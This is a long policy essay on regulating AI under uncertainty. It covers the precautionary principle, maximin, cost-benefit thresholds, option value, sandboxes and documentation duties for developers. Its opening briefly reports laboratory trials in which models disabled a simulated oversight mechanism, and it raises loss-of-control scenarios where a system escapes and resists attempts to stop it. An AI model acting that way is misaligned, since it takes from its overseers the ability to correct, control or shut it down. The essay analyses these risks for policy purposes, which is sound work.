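Extinction is plainly an unacceptable worst case, but the requirement that the threat be realistic is harder to apply. Gardiner needs this requirement because without it anyone could win an argument by inventing a catastrophe. Yet, as Sunstein points out, dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging its probability, so the requirement can only be applied roughly. The laboratory trials in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, and the cyberattacks that grew out of company experiments in summer 2026, make loss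 of control more than a logical possibility. But nobody has observed the whole sequence, in which a system escapes, resists every attempt to stop it and does irreparable damage. The threat from AI probably meets a low standard of realism, but a sceptic who demands a tested account of each step would reject it as unrealistic.

### Do the benefits of AI break the argument?

Rawls had in mind a chooser who cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the guaranteed minimum. Gardiner thought climate policy came close enough to meeting this condition, because the costs of cutting emissions, though large, were manageable. Sunstein disagrees even about climate, because a country that did everything possible to avoid the worst case would raise energy prices and increase poverty. He says removing the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and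 safety.

If advanced AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a five-year halt would lead to five million more deaths. Nobody could claim to care little about that loss, so maximin fails by Gardiner's own criteria as an argument for banning advanced AI.

The argument is stronger when it supports a particular rule. If a regulator holds back one new model for three months of testing, hospitals and laboratories can go on using the previous one, and they lose only the new model's improvements for those months. The less a measure sacrifices, the more nearly it meets the condition. But regulators hardly need a principle to justify a measure that sacrifices almost nothing. Sunstein calls this the objection from triviality, since people should obviously pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Most disputes concern measures that delay something valuable and might prevent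 something terrible.

For such cases, Sunstein proposes a rough comparison of magnitudes. Suppose a new technology could at best bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin would forbid it, which we can see is silly without knowing the odds. If the figures were reversed, maximin would look sensible. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for lesser disasters that are 90 per cent likely. Stefánsson (2018) formalises this worry in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, with proofs that show how hard it is to reconcile two plausible versions of the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

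Sunstein ends up closer to Gardiner's position than his criticisms suggest. He considers "strong protective measures" reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as one such problem. He is willing to accept that people may take too many precautions as a result.

Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops, as Taleb and colleagues later applied theirs, and others used maximin to argue against nuclear power. Sunstein finds that both cases now look badly out of date. A rule that lets people act without probabilities does little to keep them from picking the wrong threat.

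### Why the evidence may look thinner than the danger

The arguments from ruin and from maximin start from a lack of evidence. Casper and colleagues ask why evidence is lacking. The lack of recorded AI catastrophes is reassuring only if people would probably have noticed the warning signs. For example, a widely used model might have a 20 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If investigators find nothing using methods that catch nine such flaws in ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. It falls only to about 18 per cent if their methods catch one in ten.

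Casper and colleagues give several reasons to think current methods resemble the second case. Until about 2020, developers generally published the code, models and methods behind the leading systems. Since then, companies have become more selective about what they publish, and they never share some of the lessons they learn.

Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A tester can count how often a model produces openly hostile statements about a group, and a developer can train it to stop. Subtler prejudice, which shows in the associations a model makes with different people, is harder to count and remains after that training. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general ability, so a better safety score may only mean that the model has become more capable.

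An unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens, and a long run of successes can make people careless, as it did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The evidence also depends on what researchers choose to study, and companies pay for much of the work. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, the values expressed were overwhelmingly about technical performance, and far less often about user rights or ethical principles. Casper and colleagues compare the technology companies' position to the tobacco industry's in health research.

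*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from American states, found a similar imbalance in government, with industry voices carrying disproportionate weight in the committees behind the reports. The reports mostly presented AI as unavoidable and contained little discussion of slowing or refusing its adoption.

The funding argument is less one-sided than the comparison with tobacco implies. Several heads of AI companies have warned that their product might end civilisation, and cigarette makers gave no comparable warning. A company may gain from making its product sound powerful, or from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, and some foundations fund research because they fear a catastrophe. Selective disclosure is the better-supported complaint, since companies have an interest in keeping their accidents quiet. But a company may also publish little because it has few accidents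 to report. The possibility of hidden evidence is therefore a better argument for process rules than for substantive ones.

### What states may already owe under international law

Some lawyers think states are not free to wait for proof, because they already have a legal duty to take precautions. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, and that the right to life obliges states to apply it to AI.

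Many environmental treaties contain the precautionary principle, and it has spread to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring contractors on the deep seabed must take precautions even where scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues think the alarm among leading AI researchers meets that kind of standard.

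People can invoke the right to life in courts and complaint procedures. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if no death results. It also endorsed the precautionary approach for environmental damage and climate change. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to protect people from dangerous activities, such as a waste site or a reservoir near homes. Human rights law binds states, not companies, but a state must supervise the companies on its territory. Druzin and colleagues conclude from these obligations that states must assess the risks of AI and set up a framework of rules, which could include licensing. They do not specify what the rules should say.

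Each step is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority themselves. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The 2011 chamber saw only a trend towards customary status. Some scholars confine the principle to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer from a precautionary approach that the burden of proof is reversed, which leaves the strong form of the principle with little support in that court. In cases about protecting particular individuals, the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" to life, and a conjectural danger from future AI would hardly meet that test.

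The precedents also concern hazards that engineers understood. Nobody doubted that a reservoir could flood the houses below it, and the uncertainty was over whether or when it would. Experts disagree about whether the hazard of losing control over AI exists at all. The right to life can also support the case against early rules. Druzin and colleagues quote a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life, so a government that held back a useful medical system might have to defend that decision under the same right.

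The more modest claim that international law allows states to take precautions has stronger support. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges have accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted a dangerous AI product could use this to defend itself in a trade dispute.

### Does strong precaution forbid every option?

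The best-known objection comes from Sunstein's earlier book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He wrote, as quoted by Druzin and colleagues, that the principle threatens to paralyse, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, releasing a model that finds software flaws may help attackers, but withholding it may leave defenders with flaws they could have repaired. A regulator forbidden to do anything that might cause serious harm could neither release the model nor withhold it.

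This objection succeeds against a literal reading of the Wingspread statement. It doesn't apply to the weak form, which can't produce a contradiction because it doesn't require any particular measure. For the same reason, the weak form gives a regulator little help in choosing a measure. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, questions whether it makes sense to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong, and prefers a collection of practices like those used in navigation.

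Taleb and colleagues apply precaution only where ruin is possible, which leaves most of life unaffected. Critics object that by this logic nobody should cross the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that people look before crossing, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to the rest of humanity. Gardiner's condition of realism also limits the principle, by excluding far-fetched stories on both sides. A regulator who applies it may find that only one option has a credible path to catastrophe, in which case maximin clearly rules that option out.

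Sunstein accepts much of this. In the same book, he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Citing him against every precautionary rule for AI therefore leaves out part of his view. But if restricting AI could also realistically lead to catastrophe, the paralysis returns, because precaution then counts against both restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted.

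### Could slowing AI itself be ruinous?

If a careful developer slows down and a careless one does not, the careless one may build the dangerous system first. This is a serious objection to a rule that binds only some of the leading developers. The objection would be much weaker against an agreement that covered all of them, if governments could enforce it.

Giving up or delaying advanced AI could also prolong dangers that it might help to remove, such as pandemics. Suppose these other dangers have a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of ending civilisation, and that advanced AI would eliminate them. Under a permanent ban, the chance of ruin over 10,000 years would be about 63 per cent, whereas a five-year delay would add only about one in two thousand. On these invented figures, the delay improves humanity's chances if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.05 percentage points. Someone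 who puts that risk at 10 per cent would readily accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent would refuse, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for the added danger.

The precaution could also create a new danger. Taleb and colleagues warn that interventions to prevent a disaster often cause unforeseen ones, and they would rather remove the activity that causes the threat than add new structures to control it. By that standard, declining to train a certain kind of system is a sounder precaution than a licensing scheme, which could create the dependence on a few models that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

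All of these paths are possible, and the competitive one is realistic enough that a regulator has to plan for it. They are a much stronger argument against permanent or one-sided restrictions than against a short delay that every leading developer observes.

Vredenburgh describes a weakness in waiting. Some philosophers expect that only a serious accident would persuade governments to ban dangerous AI. The accident would have to be bad enough to change minds and mild enough to survive, and a regulator who deliberately left safety rules loose in the hope of one would be using its victims as a means. The accident might also not come in time. Before 2008, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules even as the whole system grew more fragile. If AI weakens institutions in the same gradual way, a large disaster may come without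 a smaller one first to prompt stricter rules.

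## The view that both kinds of regulatory mistake should be weighed

People who demand observed harm before a costly rule mainly want to avoid false alarms, while those who demand precaution against ruin are more worried about missing a real danger. The third group, mostly economists, would weight the loss from each mistake by the probability of making it and choose the course with the smaller expected loss.

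### The innovation principle

In 2013 an industry group called the European Risk Forum wrote to the heads of the European Union's institutions to propose an "innovation principle". Under this principle, whenever officials consider a policy or rule, its effect on innovation "should be assessed and addressed". The OECD's *The PP and innovation* explains that the principle has no legal basis of its own, although the European Commission uses it as a guide when it drafts laws. Some critics see it as a lobbyists' device for neutralising precaution.

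Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the two principles are compatible in their weak forms. The Rio wording of the precautionary principle requires a regulator to count the damage from permitting something harmful, the weak innovation principle requires the same regulator to count the benefits lost by blocking something safe, and a complete estimate includes both.

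In their strongest forms, the two positions conflict, and each treats one kind of mistake as worth avoiding whatever the consequences. In 2002 the president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that risky activities should stop until science shows that the damage "will not occur", which hardly any developer could prove. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wrote in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

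Kaivanto reconciles the two partly by reading both modestly. He takes the "cost-effective measures" of the Rio text to mean measures whose benefits exceed their costs, which brings the precautionary principle close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as he more or less accepts. He calls the principle a "patch" for the scientific convention of reporting an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time, whatever the consequences of being wrong. Regulators who weighed those consequences directly would not need the principle.

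### The probability at which a restriction pays

Suppose a regulator must either block a technology for good or permit it for good. Blocking a safe technology loses B, permitting a harmful one loses L, and a correct decision loses nothing. If the probability of harm is p, permitting loses p × L on average and blocking loses (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

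p > B / (B + L)

If B is 10 and L is 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. At a probability of 25 per cent, the average loss is 247.5 from permitting and 7.5 from blocking, so the regulator should block. At 0.1 per cent, the average loss is about 1 from permitting and about 10 from blocking, so the regulator should permit. Both probabilities are within the range forecasters have given for an AI catastrophe.

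The regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, which is 1 per cent with these costs. A person who believes it is 2 per cent and a person who believes it is 50 per cent should therefore vote the same way. But estimates for AI range from well below 1 per cent to well above it.

The threshold also depends on the measure. Kaivanto insists that one must name a specific intervention before judging whether precaution is justified, because a ban and a testing requirement have different costs. If a test costs 0.1 when the technology is safe and prevents half the loss when it is harmful, the threshold falls from 1 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 0.1 per cent should then support the test but oppose the ban.

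Kaivanto would count a restriction's harmful side effects against it in the calculation, including any new dangers it creates. When governments phased out CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, manufacturers turned to substitutes that did much less damage or none. Some of these substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries.

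### When evidence could change the decision

So far the regulator has acted on a probability without running tests. Kaivanto adds tests using signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding whether a noisy reading contains a real signal. If each technology received a danger score, harmful technologies would score higher on average, but some harmless ones would score higher than some harmful ones. The regulator would therefore have to choose a cut-off and would sometimes be wrong.

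Discriminability measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores within each group). If the scores follow bell curves and the averages are 2 standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies about 16 per cent of each group. If the averages are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, it misclassifies 46 per cent, which is little better than tossing a coin.

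The halfway point is the best cut-off only when the two mistakes have equal expected costs. Otherwise the regulator should compare those costs:

expected cost ratio = (1 − p) × B / (p × L)

The best cut-off is the score that is this many times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a safe one. With the figures above and a 0.1 per cent prior probability of harm, the ratio is about 10, so the regulator should restrict the technology only if its score is at least ten times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a safe one. With a prior of 25 per cent, the ratio is about 0.03, so the regulator should permit the technology only if its score is more than about 33 times as likely to come from a safe technology as from a harmful one.

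The ratio can fall into one of three zones. When it is very low, almost no realistic score would justify permitting the technology, so the regulator should stop it without waiting (Kaivanto's "red light"). When it is very high, almost no score would justify stopping the technology, so the regulator should permit it (the "green light"). In between, the score could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor (the "amber light").

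Better tests widen the amber zone. Suppose a regulator stops waiting and blocks a technology once even a safe one would have less than a 0.4 per cent chance of passing. If the tests have a discriminability of 0.2, the regulator stops waiting when the expected loss from permitting reaches 1.7 times the expected loss from blocking. If the discriminability is 2, the ratio has to reach about 1,500 to one. The person whose estimate is 25 per cent, and whose ratio is therefore 33 to one, should block the technology at once if the tests are poor but wait for the results if the tests are good.

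In Kaivanto's model, a regulator has no reason to wait for a test that could not change the decision, and should act on the costs straight away. This differs from a common reaction to weak science, which is to wait for better evidence. Depending on the costs, acting can mean either permitting the technology or stopping it.

The model may also explain why the public debate is so polarised. People who distrust the researchers treat the evidence as unable to distinguish dangerous AI from safe AI, and the amber zone then disappears. Among them, those who think a missed danger would be even slightly worse than an unnecessary restriction want to stop AI, and those who think the opposite want to remove every restriction.

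### What a delay can buy

A temporary decision has a value that a permanent one lacks, because better tests may arrive later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that nobody could restore once a developer had built on it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their reasoning with a forest. Clearing it now cannot be undone, whereas keeping it for now leaves both choices open until people know more about its value. The gain from keeping the choice open is the quasi-option value. It exists even for someone who is not averse to risk, but it disappears if people will learn nothing new.

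The same reasoning applies to a technology over two periods. Suppose that delaying a safe technology for one period loses 1, and that using a harmful one for one period loses 20 if the regulator then withdraws it. In both cases, conclusive evidence arrives at the end of the first period.

| Decision | Loss if safe | Loss if harmful | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
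| Permit for good | 0 | 990 | 0.99 | 247.5 |
| Block for good | 10 | 0 | 9.99 | 7.5 |
| Block for one period, then decide | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Permit for one period, then decide | 0 | 20 | 0.02 | 5 |

The two forecasters disagree completely about a permanent ban but much less about a delay. A delay is by far the best choice for the forecaster whose estimate is 25 per cent, and it is almost exactly as good as permanent permission for the one whose estimate is 0.1 per cent. A reversible permission is also better than a permanent ban for both of them, so even a pessimist has a reason to allow a trial if nobody would learn anything by waiting.

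These results depend on the evidence arriving and the decision being reversible. At a probability of 0.5 per cent, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the evidence is at least one in five. For someone who puts the probability at 25 per cent, the trial is no better than a ban once the chance that withdrawal fails, causing the full loss of 990, reaches about 1 per cent. Keeping the chance of failure below that is hard for an open model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

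A trial also does more damage when the harm spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that the losses from late intervention can multiply, while those from early intervention only add up. If the harm of 20 doubled every month and officials took four months to act, it would reach 320.

The rule itself may be hard to reverse. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* cites an estimate that 67 per cent of US regulations have never been updated, and notes that legislators repeatedly extended the Patriot Act, a surveillance law initially due to expire in 2005. If the technology is safe, a block meant to be temporary but with a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent loses 1.9 on average, nearly twice the figure in the table. Waiting before regulating therefore has value too.

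Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out how far the case for keeping options open extends. When one choice is irreversible and the other leaves both open, the prospect of better information can only weaken the case for the irreversible one. Likewise, a planner who can turn farmland into roads but not back again should pave less at first if she expects to learn more.

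With milder kinds of irreversibility, the prospect of learning more can favour either more caution or less. A household cannot recover money it spends today, so if it expects better information about investments, it has a reason to save more now. It also has a reason to save less, because good information will make its savings go further. Which reason prevails depends on its attitude to risk. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the prospect of learning more always favours caution when a technology is partly irreversible.

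### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who apply these ideas to AI disagree about where the evidence will come from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. If the technology has a 25 per cent chance of being disaster-prone, and a disaster would take ten years on average to occur if it is, then ten years without a disaster reduce that chance to about 11 per cent. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology in a few low-risk sectors first and spread it faster as confidence in its safety grows.

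Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology which improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. They assume that this damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so rapid progress makes a mistake more harmful, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large gains still to come.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that regulators discover harms only through real use. Faster adoption is then generally better because problems are found sooner, and the case for it is even stronger if adoption is reversible.

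Each assumption fits some AI risks. Testers can check before release whether a model gives useful instructions for making a poison, but they would struggle to learn how years of conversation with a chatbot affect lonely teenagers unless some teenagers use one. A single recommendation to speed up or slow down AI as a whole is therefore unlikely to suit every risk.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning and proposes a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the developer learns or how far its interests differ from society's. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the regulator still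 needs an initial probability of harm and an estimate of the gains and losses at each scale, which are the numbers in dispute.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product with few users or in a simulated setting, usually for about six months. The regulator may suspend some of the normal rules during the trial. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the term in 2016, and Kaivanto cites a database that listed 142 active sandboxes worldwide by 2024, most of them for financial products. In May 2024, the UK's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI.

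In terms of Kaivanto's model, a sandbox reduces the loss from permitting something harmful, because few people are exposed. This keeps the technology in the amber zone while the regulator learns to tell good products from bad ones. If harm grows in proportion to use, a trial with 1 per cent of the eventual users reduces the loss from 990 to about 10. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) adds that trials should supply evidence for changing the rules. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) argues that a regulator should widen or narrow a sandbox only when its own view of the product's safety changes.

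Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a general procedure. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial on a limited group, and after a trial either approves the product or withdraws it. Trials are most useful when uncertainty is high and release is reversible. Their example of a voluntary trial is Project Glasswing, under which the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Their model also allows for harms that emerge only in the long run, so even a successful trial leaves some doubt.

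Kaivanto himself doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose models. A regulator can list what might go wrong with software that reads X-rays, but cannot list everything that careless or malicious people might do with a system that writes text, makes phone calls and operates other programs.

Keeping a trial small also limits only the harms that grow with the number of users. The experiments behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026 involved models that companies had not released, so limiting the number of customers would have made no difference. Such systems need technical containment, and the regulator has to know before the trial begins that it will hold.

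### Unknown inputs and losses without a price

The formula gives a clear answer only to someone who already has B, L and p. If L is 99,990 instead of 990, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and both forecasters should want the ban. If L stays at 990 and B is also 990, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and neither should. An advocate could support almost any policy by adjusting figures that nobody can check. Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups would fight over every input, and offers his model mainly as a way to organise the argument.

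The OECD imagines a regulator who has to approve the first steam engine with today's knowledge of climate change. The regulator might well refuse, which would mean forgoing industrialisation and the escape from general scarcity. Someone living in 1800 could not have estimated either the climate damage from approval or the benefits lost by refusal. The OECD suggests permitting the technology with small pilots and regular reviews. This would have helped with exploding boilers but probably not with climate change, because whole economies depended on coal long before a review could have detected any warming.

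Writing the figures down can still help two people who disagree about a ban find out whether they differ over the probability, the benefits or the size of the loss. Only some of those differences call for more research. Anyone who permits or blocks a technology without writing the figures down is still acting as though the probability were above or below the threshold.

Some people refuse to weigh the two kinds of mistake because they think no gain could make up for certain losses. Psychologists call such commitments "protected values". Someone who holds that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a species has, in effect, set L at infinity, which makes the threshold zero. Kaivanto excludes protected values from his model because they allow no trade-offs and because opponents with different protected values could never agree.

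Few people apply such values consistently to small risks. Someone who says that no sum of money is worth a human life will still drive to the shops, putting pedestrians at a very slight risk for convenience. This suggests that most people accept trade-offs when the probability of harm is low enough. But drivers and pedestrians are mostly the same people, so those endangered by driving generally benefit from it too.

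### Gains for some and risks for others

The formula includes everyone's losses, but a developer considers only its own. A company that received the whole benefit of 10 but bore only a tenth of the harm would face a loss of 99 instead of 990, so it would hold back only if the chance of harm exceeded about 9 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, it would release a technology that society should block. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

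Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm, so that the company takes the full harm into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax fails when developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. A developer who sincerely put the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent would weigh a benefit of 10 against an expected tax of about 1, and would go ahead even if the regulator put the chance at 25 per cent.

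For this reason they want the regulator to decide on release directly. In their model, they take society's beliefs as the standard and assume that developers are more optimistic than society. If the regulator had misjudged the risk, the same procedure would enforce its mistake.

Even a correct total does not show who bears the losses and who gains. A policy with the smallest expected loss may give most of the benefit to a company's customers and most of the danger to people who never use its product. Those who gain can compensate others for lost income and for many injuries, but they cannot compensate the dead. People at risk of being killed would therefore have to receive their share of the benefits beforehand, and the formula gives the same result whether or not they do.

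## The view that rules should work whatever the true risk and should produce evidence

Weighing the two kinds of mistake requires a probability of harm, and no estimate for an AI catastrophe is widely accepted. A fourth group of writers looks for rules that people can support without first agreeing on one. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public institutions cannot base their policy on one forecast of technical progress up to 2030, and that they should neither wait passively for certainty nor rush because suppliers or politicians press them to.

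People arrive at this view from different starting points. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of catastrophic risk too unreliable to guide policy, so they want measures that would help even if that risk were negligible. Casper and colleagues worry more about the risks. They think evidence is scarce partly because nobody obliges developers to produce it, so they want rules that do.

### When a measure is worth having at any probability

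A measure meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition if its everyday benefits alone cover its cost. Suppose it costs C, brings a benefit D by reducing harms that already occur, and would prevent a share r of a catastrophic loss L that has probability p. It is worthwhile when

D + p × r × L > C

If D is larger than C, this holds for every value of p, including zero.

For example, a hospital group might spend £1 million a year on offline copies of its records that save it £10 million in each ransomware attack. If ordinary criminals already hit the group once every five years on average, the copies save £2 million a year, twice what they cost. The group can justify this spending without knowing whether AI will make attacks more frequent, and the copies will save more if it does.

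Many proposals fall a little short of this. A testing programme might cost 0.5, have everyday benefits of 0.3 and prevent a tenth of a loss of 990. It would then be worthwhile only to someone who put the probability of catastrophe above about 0.2 per cent. That threshold is lower than the 1 per cent that a permanent ban required with the same loss.

### Rules that make developers produce evidence

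Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for regulation and call them all "risk-agnostic" because none requires assuming that a particular danger is real. They compare substantive rules to a ban on a food ingredient, which limits what a company may sell, and process rules to a nutrition labeling requirement, which only makes the company tell buyers what is inside.

The first goal is a public institute that studies risks and evaluates systems. Developers would also register their most advanced systems with the government, including systems they do not plan to release. Including unreleased systems matters because the models behind the cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 had not been released.

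Most of the other goals would require developers to document their systems and the risks. A developer would record what a system is for, how much computing power went into it, how the company protects it from theft and whether there is a procedure for shutting it down. It would assess the risks itself, hire an independent assessor to do the same, and report on how people use the system after release. It would give the full documents to the authorities and publish a redacted version. The remaining goals include labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

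Casper and colleagues expect these documents to change companies' behaviour as well as inform the regulator. Companies now have a legal reason to avoid writing down dangers, as Ford found in the American case *Grimshaw v. Ford*. If every developer had to keep records, and courts could compare them with competitors' records, sparse records would themselves look bad. This is plausible, but companies would also benefit from looking like their competitors. Developers could all buy the same template from the same consultants, and a regulator without technical staff might not notice.

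The fifteen goals also help with a dispute over thresholds. Some proposed laws apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of money or computing power. Critics object that neither measures danger well, and Casper and colleagues agree. But if the rule only requires registration, wrongly including a harmless model means only that its developer has to do some paperwork. If the rule banned release, the same mistake would deprive people of a useful product.

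In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against the fifteen goals. Their ratings add up as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Only proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
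| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Later laws have made parts of this comparison out of date. The totals also give every goal the same weight, so the British institute, which worked without an AI statute, counts for as much as a legal duty to report accidents. The gaps are more informative than the ranking. No jurisdiction fully required an independent risk assessment, and none let courts compare developers' records. Only the European Union had adopted rules for reporting incidents or for monitoring how people use a system after its release. These duties are the most likely to reveal information that a developer would prefer not to publish.

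Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave similar advice. Eight measures stood out for reducing large-scale risks of four kinds, including weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. The paper concluded that the law should require robust reporting, independent oversight and several layers of protection. A measure that helps against such different dangers is a good candidate when people disagree about which danger is real. But the survey measured expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown how much such duties reduce harm.

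OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to carry out the most demanding of the fifteen duties, such as assessing risks and releasing systems in stages. Casper and colleagues cite these promises in reply to companies that call the duties a heavy burden. This answers the objection for large companies, but the burden would be much heavier for a firm of twenty people, which is a reason to keep a threshold even if computing power is a crude one.

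A second worry is that reports will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only because the information had persuaded policymakers, and they say a democracy should not protect itself from information about what it consumes. They assume that officials will interpret the information correctly. But a company that searches hard for faults will report more of them than a careless rival, so a legislature that only counted reports would punish the more careful company.

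### Measuring harm by a common standard

Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking the harm AI does, which would help here. They wrote *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* in November 2026, while Washington was debating whether to slow AI development.

The proposal needs both a standard definition and independent checks. Suppose two chatbots each give dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, or 1,000 times in 10 million. One company's reviewers catch half the cases, so it reports 500. The other company counts only complaints, which 2 per cent of affected users make, so it reports 20. The second chatbot looks 25 times as safe, although the two are equally dangerous. A standard definition would make both companies count the same thing, but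 one could still search harder than the other, so an independent body would also have to check the same number of conversations from each.

Such a system would produce evidence from repeated cases, which even the strictest sceptics accept. It would work best for frequent harms that someone can trace to a product, but it could not record a catastrophe that has not happened.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a way to get at least some figures for that case. For years the American government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Analysts can estimate the damage from a defined event, such as a week without card payments, before they know how likely it is. They can also find out which companies would go bankrupt and which losses are uninsured. In the formula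 above, the exercise helps estimate L but leaves p as uncertain as before. It would also do little for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### Limiting the damage without predicting it

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), an article published on the OECD's AI policy site in December 2026, presents a *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*. Three researchers wrote the guide with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Ordinary risk assessment multiplies an event's likelihood by its severity, but for many AI risks nobody can estimate one or both reliably. The guide therefore advises governments not to rely only on such predictions but also to make society more resilient by reducing its vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

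Building codes reduce vulnerability in this sense. Engineers know which buildings would collapse in a large earthquake, even though nobody can predict when the next one will happen. A bank can similarly confirm every large transfer through a second channel, so that a faked voice on the telephone is not enough to move the money. This helps prevent fraud whether or not the fraudster uses AI.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compared how vulnerable experts thought each sector of the economy was with how much attention federal AI documents gave it. The largest gaps were in finance and health care, which suggests American officials might start there. Some documents call for departments to coordinate on security but don't assign any of them a task. The measure is limited because a sector can be well protected by older laws that never mention AI.

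Foresters cut firebreaks, which limit a fire's spread however it starts. The equivalent for AI might be a rule that forbids a region's hospitals from all depending on one model, or one that requires an operator to be able to disconnect a faulty system from the others. Such a rule would somewhat reduce everyday efficiency, since one shared system is usually cheaper to run than three.

The capacity to adapt is harder to see and easier to lose. Experts convened by the World Health Organization can choose new strains for the influenza vaccine twice a year because the laboratories and the procedure already exist when a new strain appears. Régis and colleagues report that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. A firm that has dismissed everyone who could do a job without AI can't switch the AI off, whatever a regulator later discovers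 about it. Keeping some of those people, or at least their written procedures, leaves the firm able to switch it off.

Howell (2024) also separates managing risk from managing uncertainty in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, but she concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, because rules built on risk assessment cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about beforehand. Her objection also applies to the fifteen goals, because a developer's risk assessment will list only the risks that somebody has thought of.

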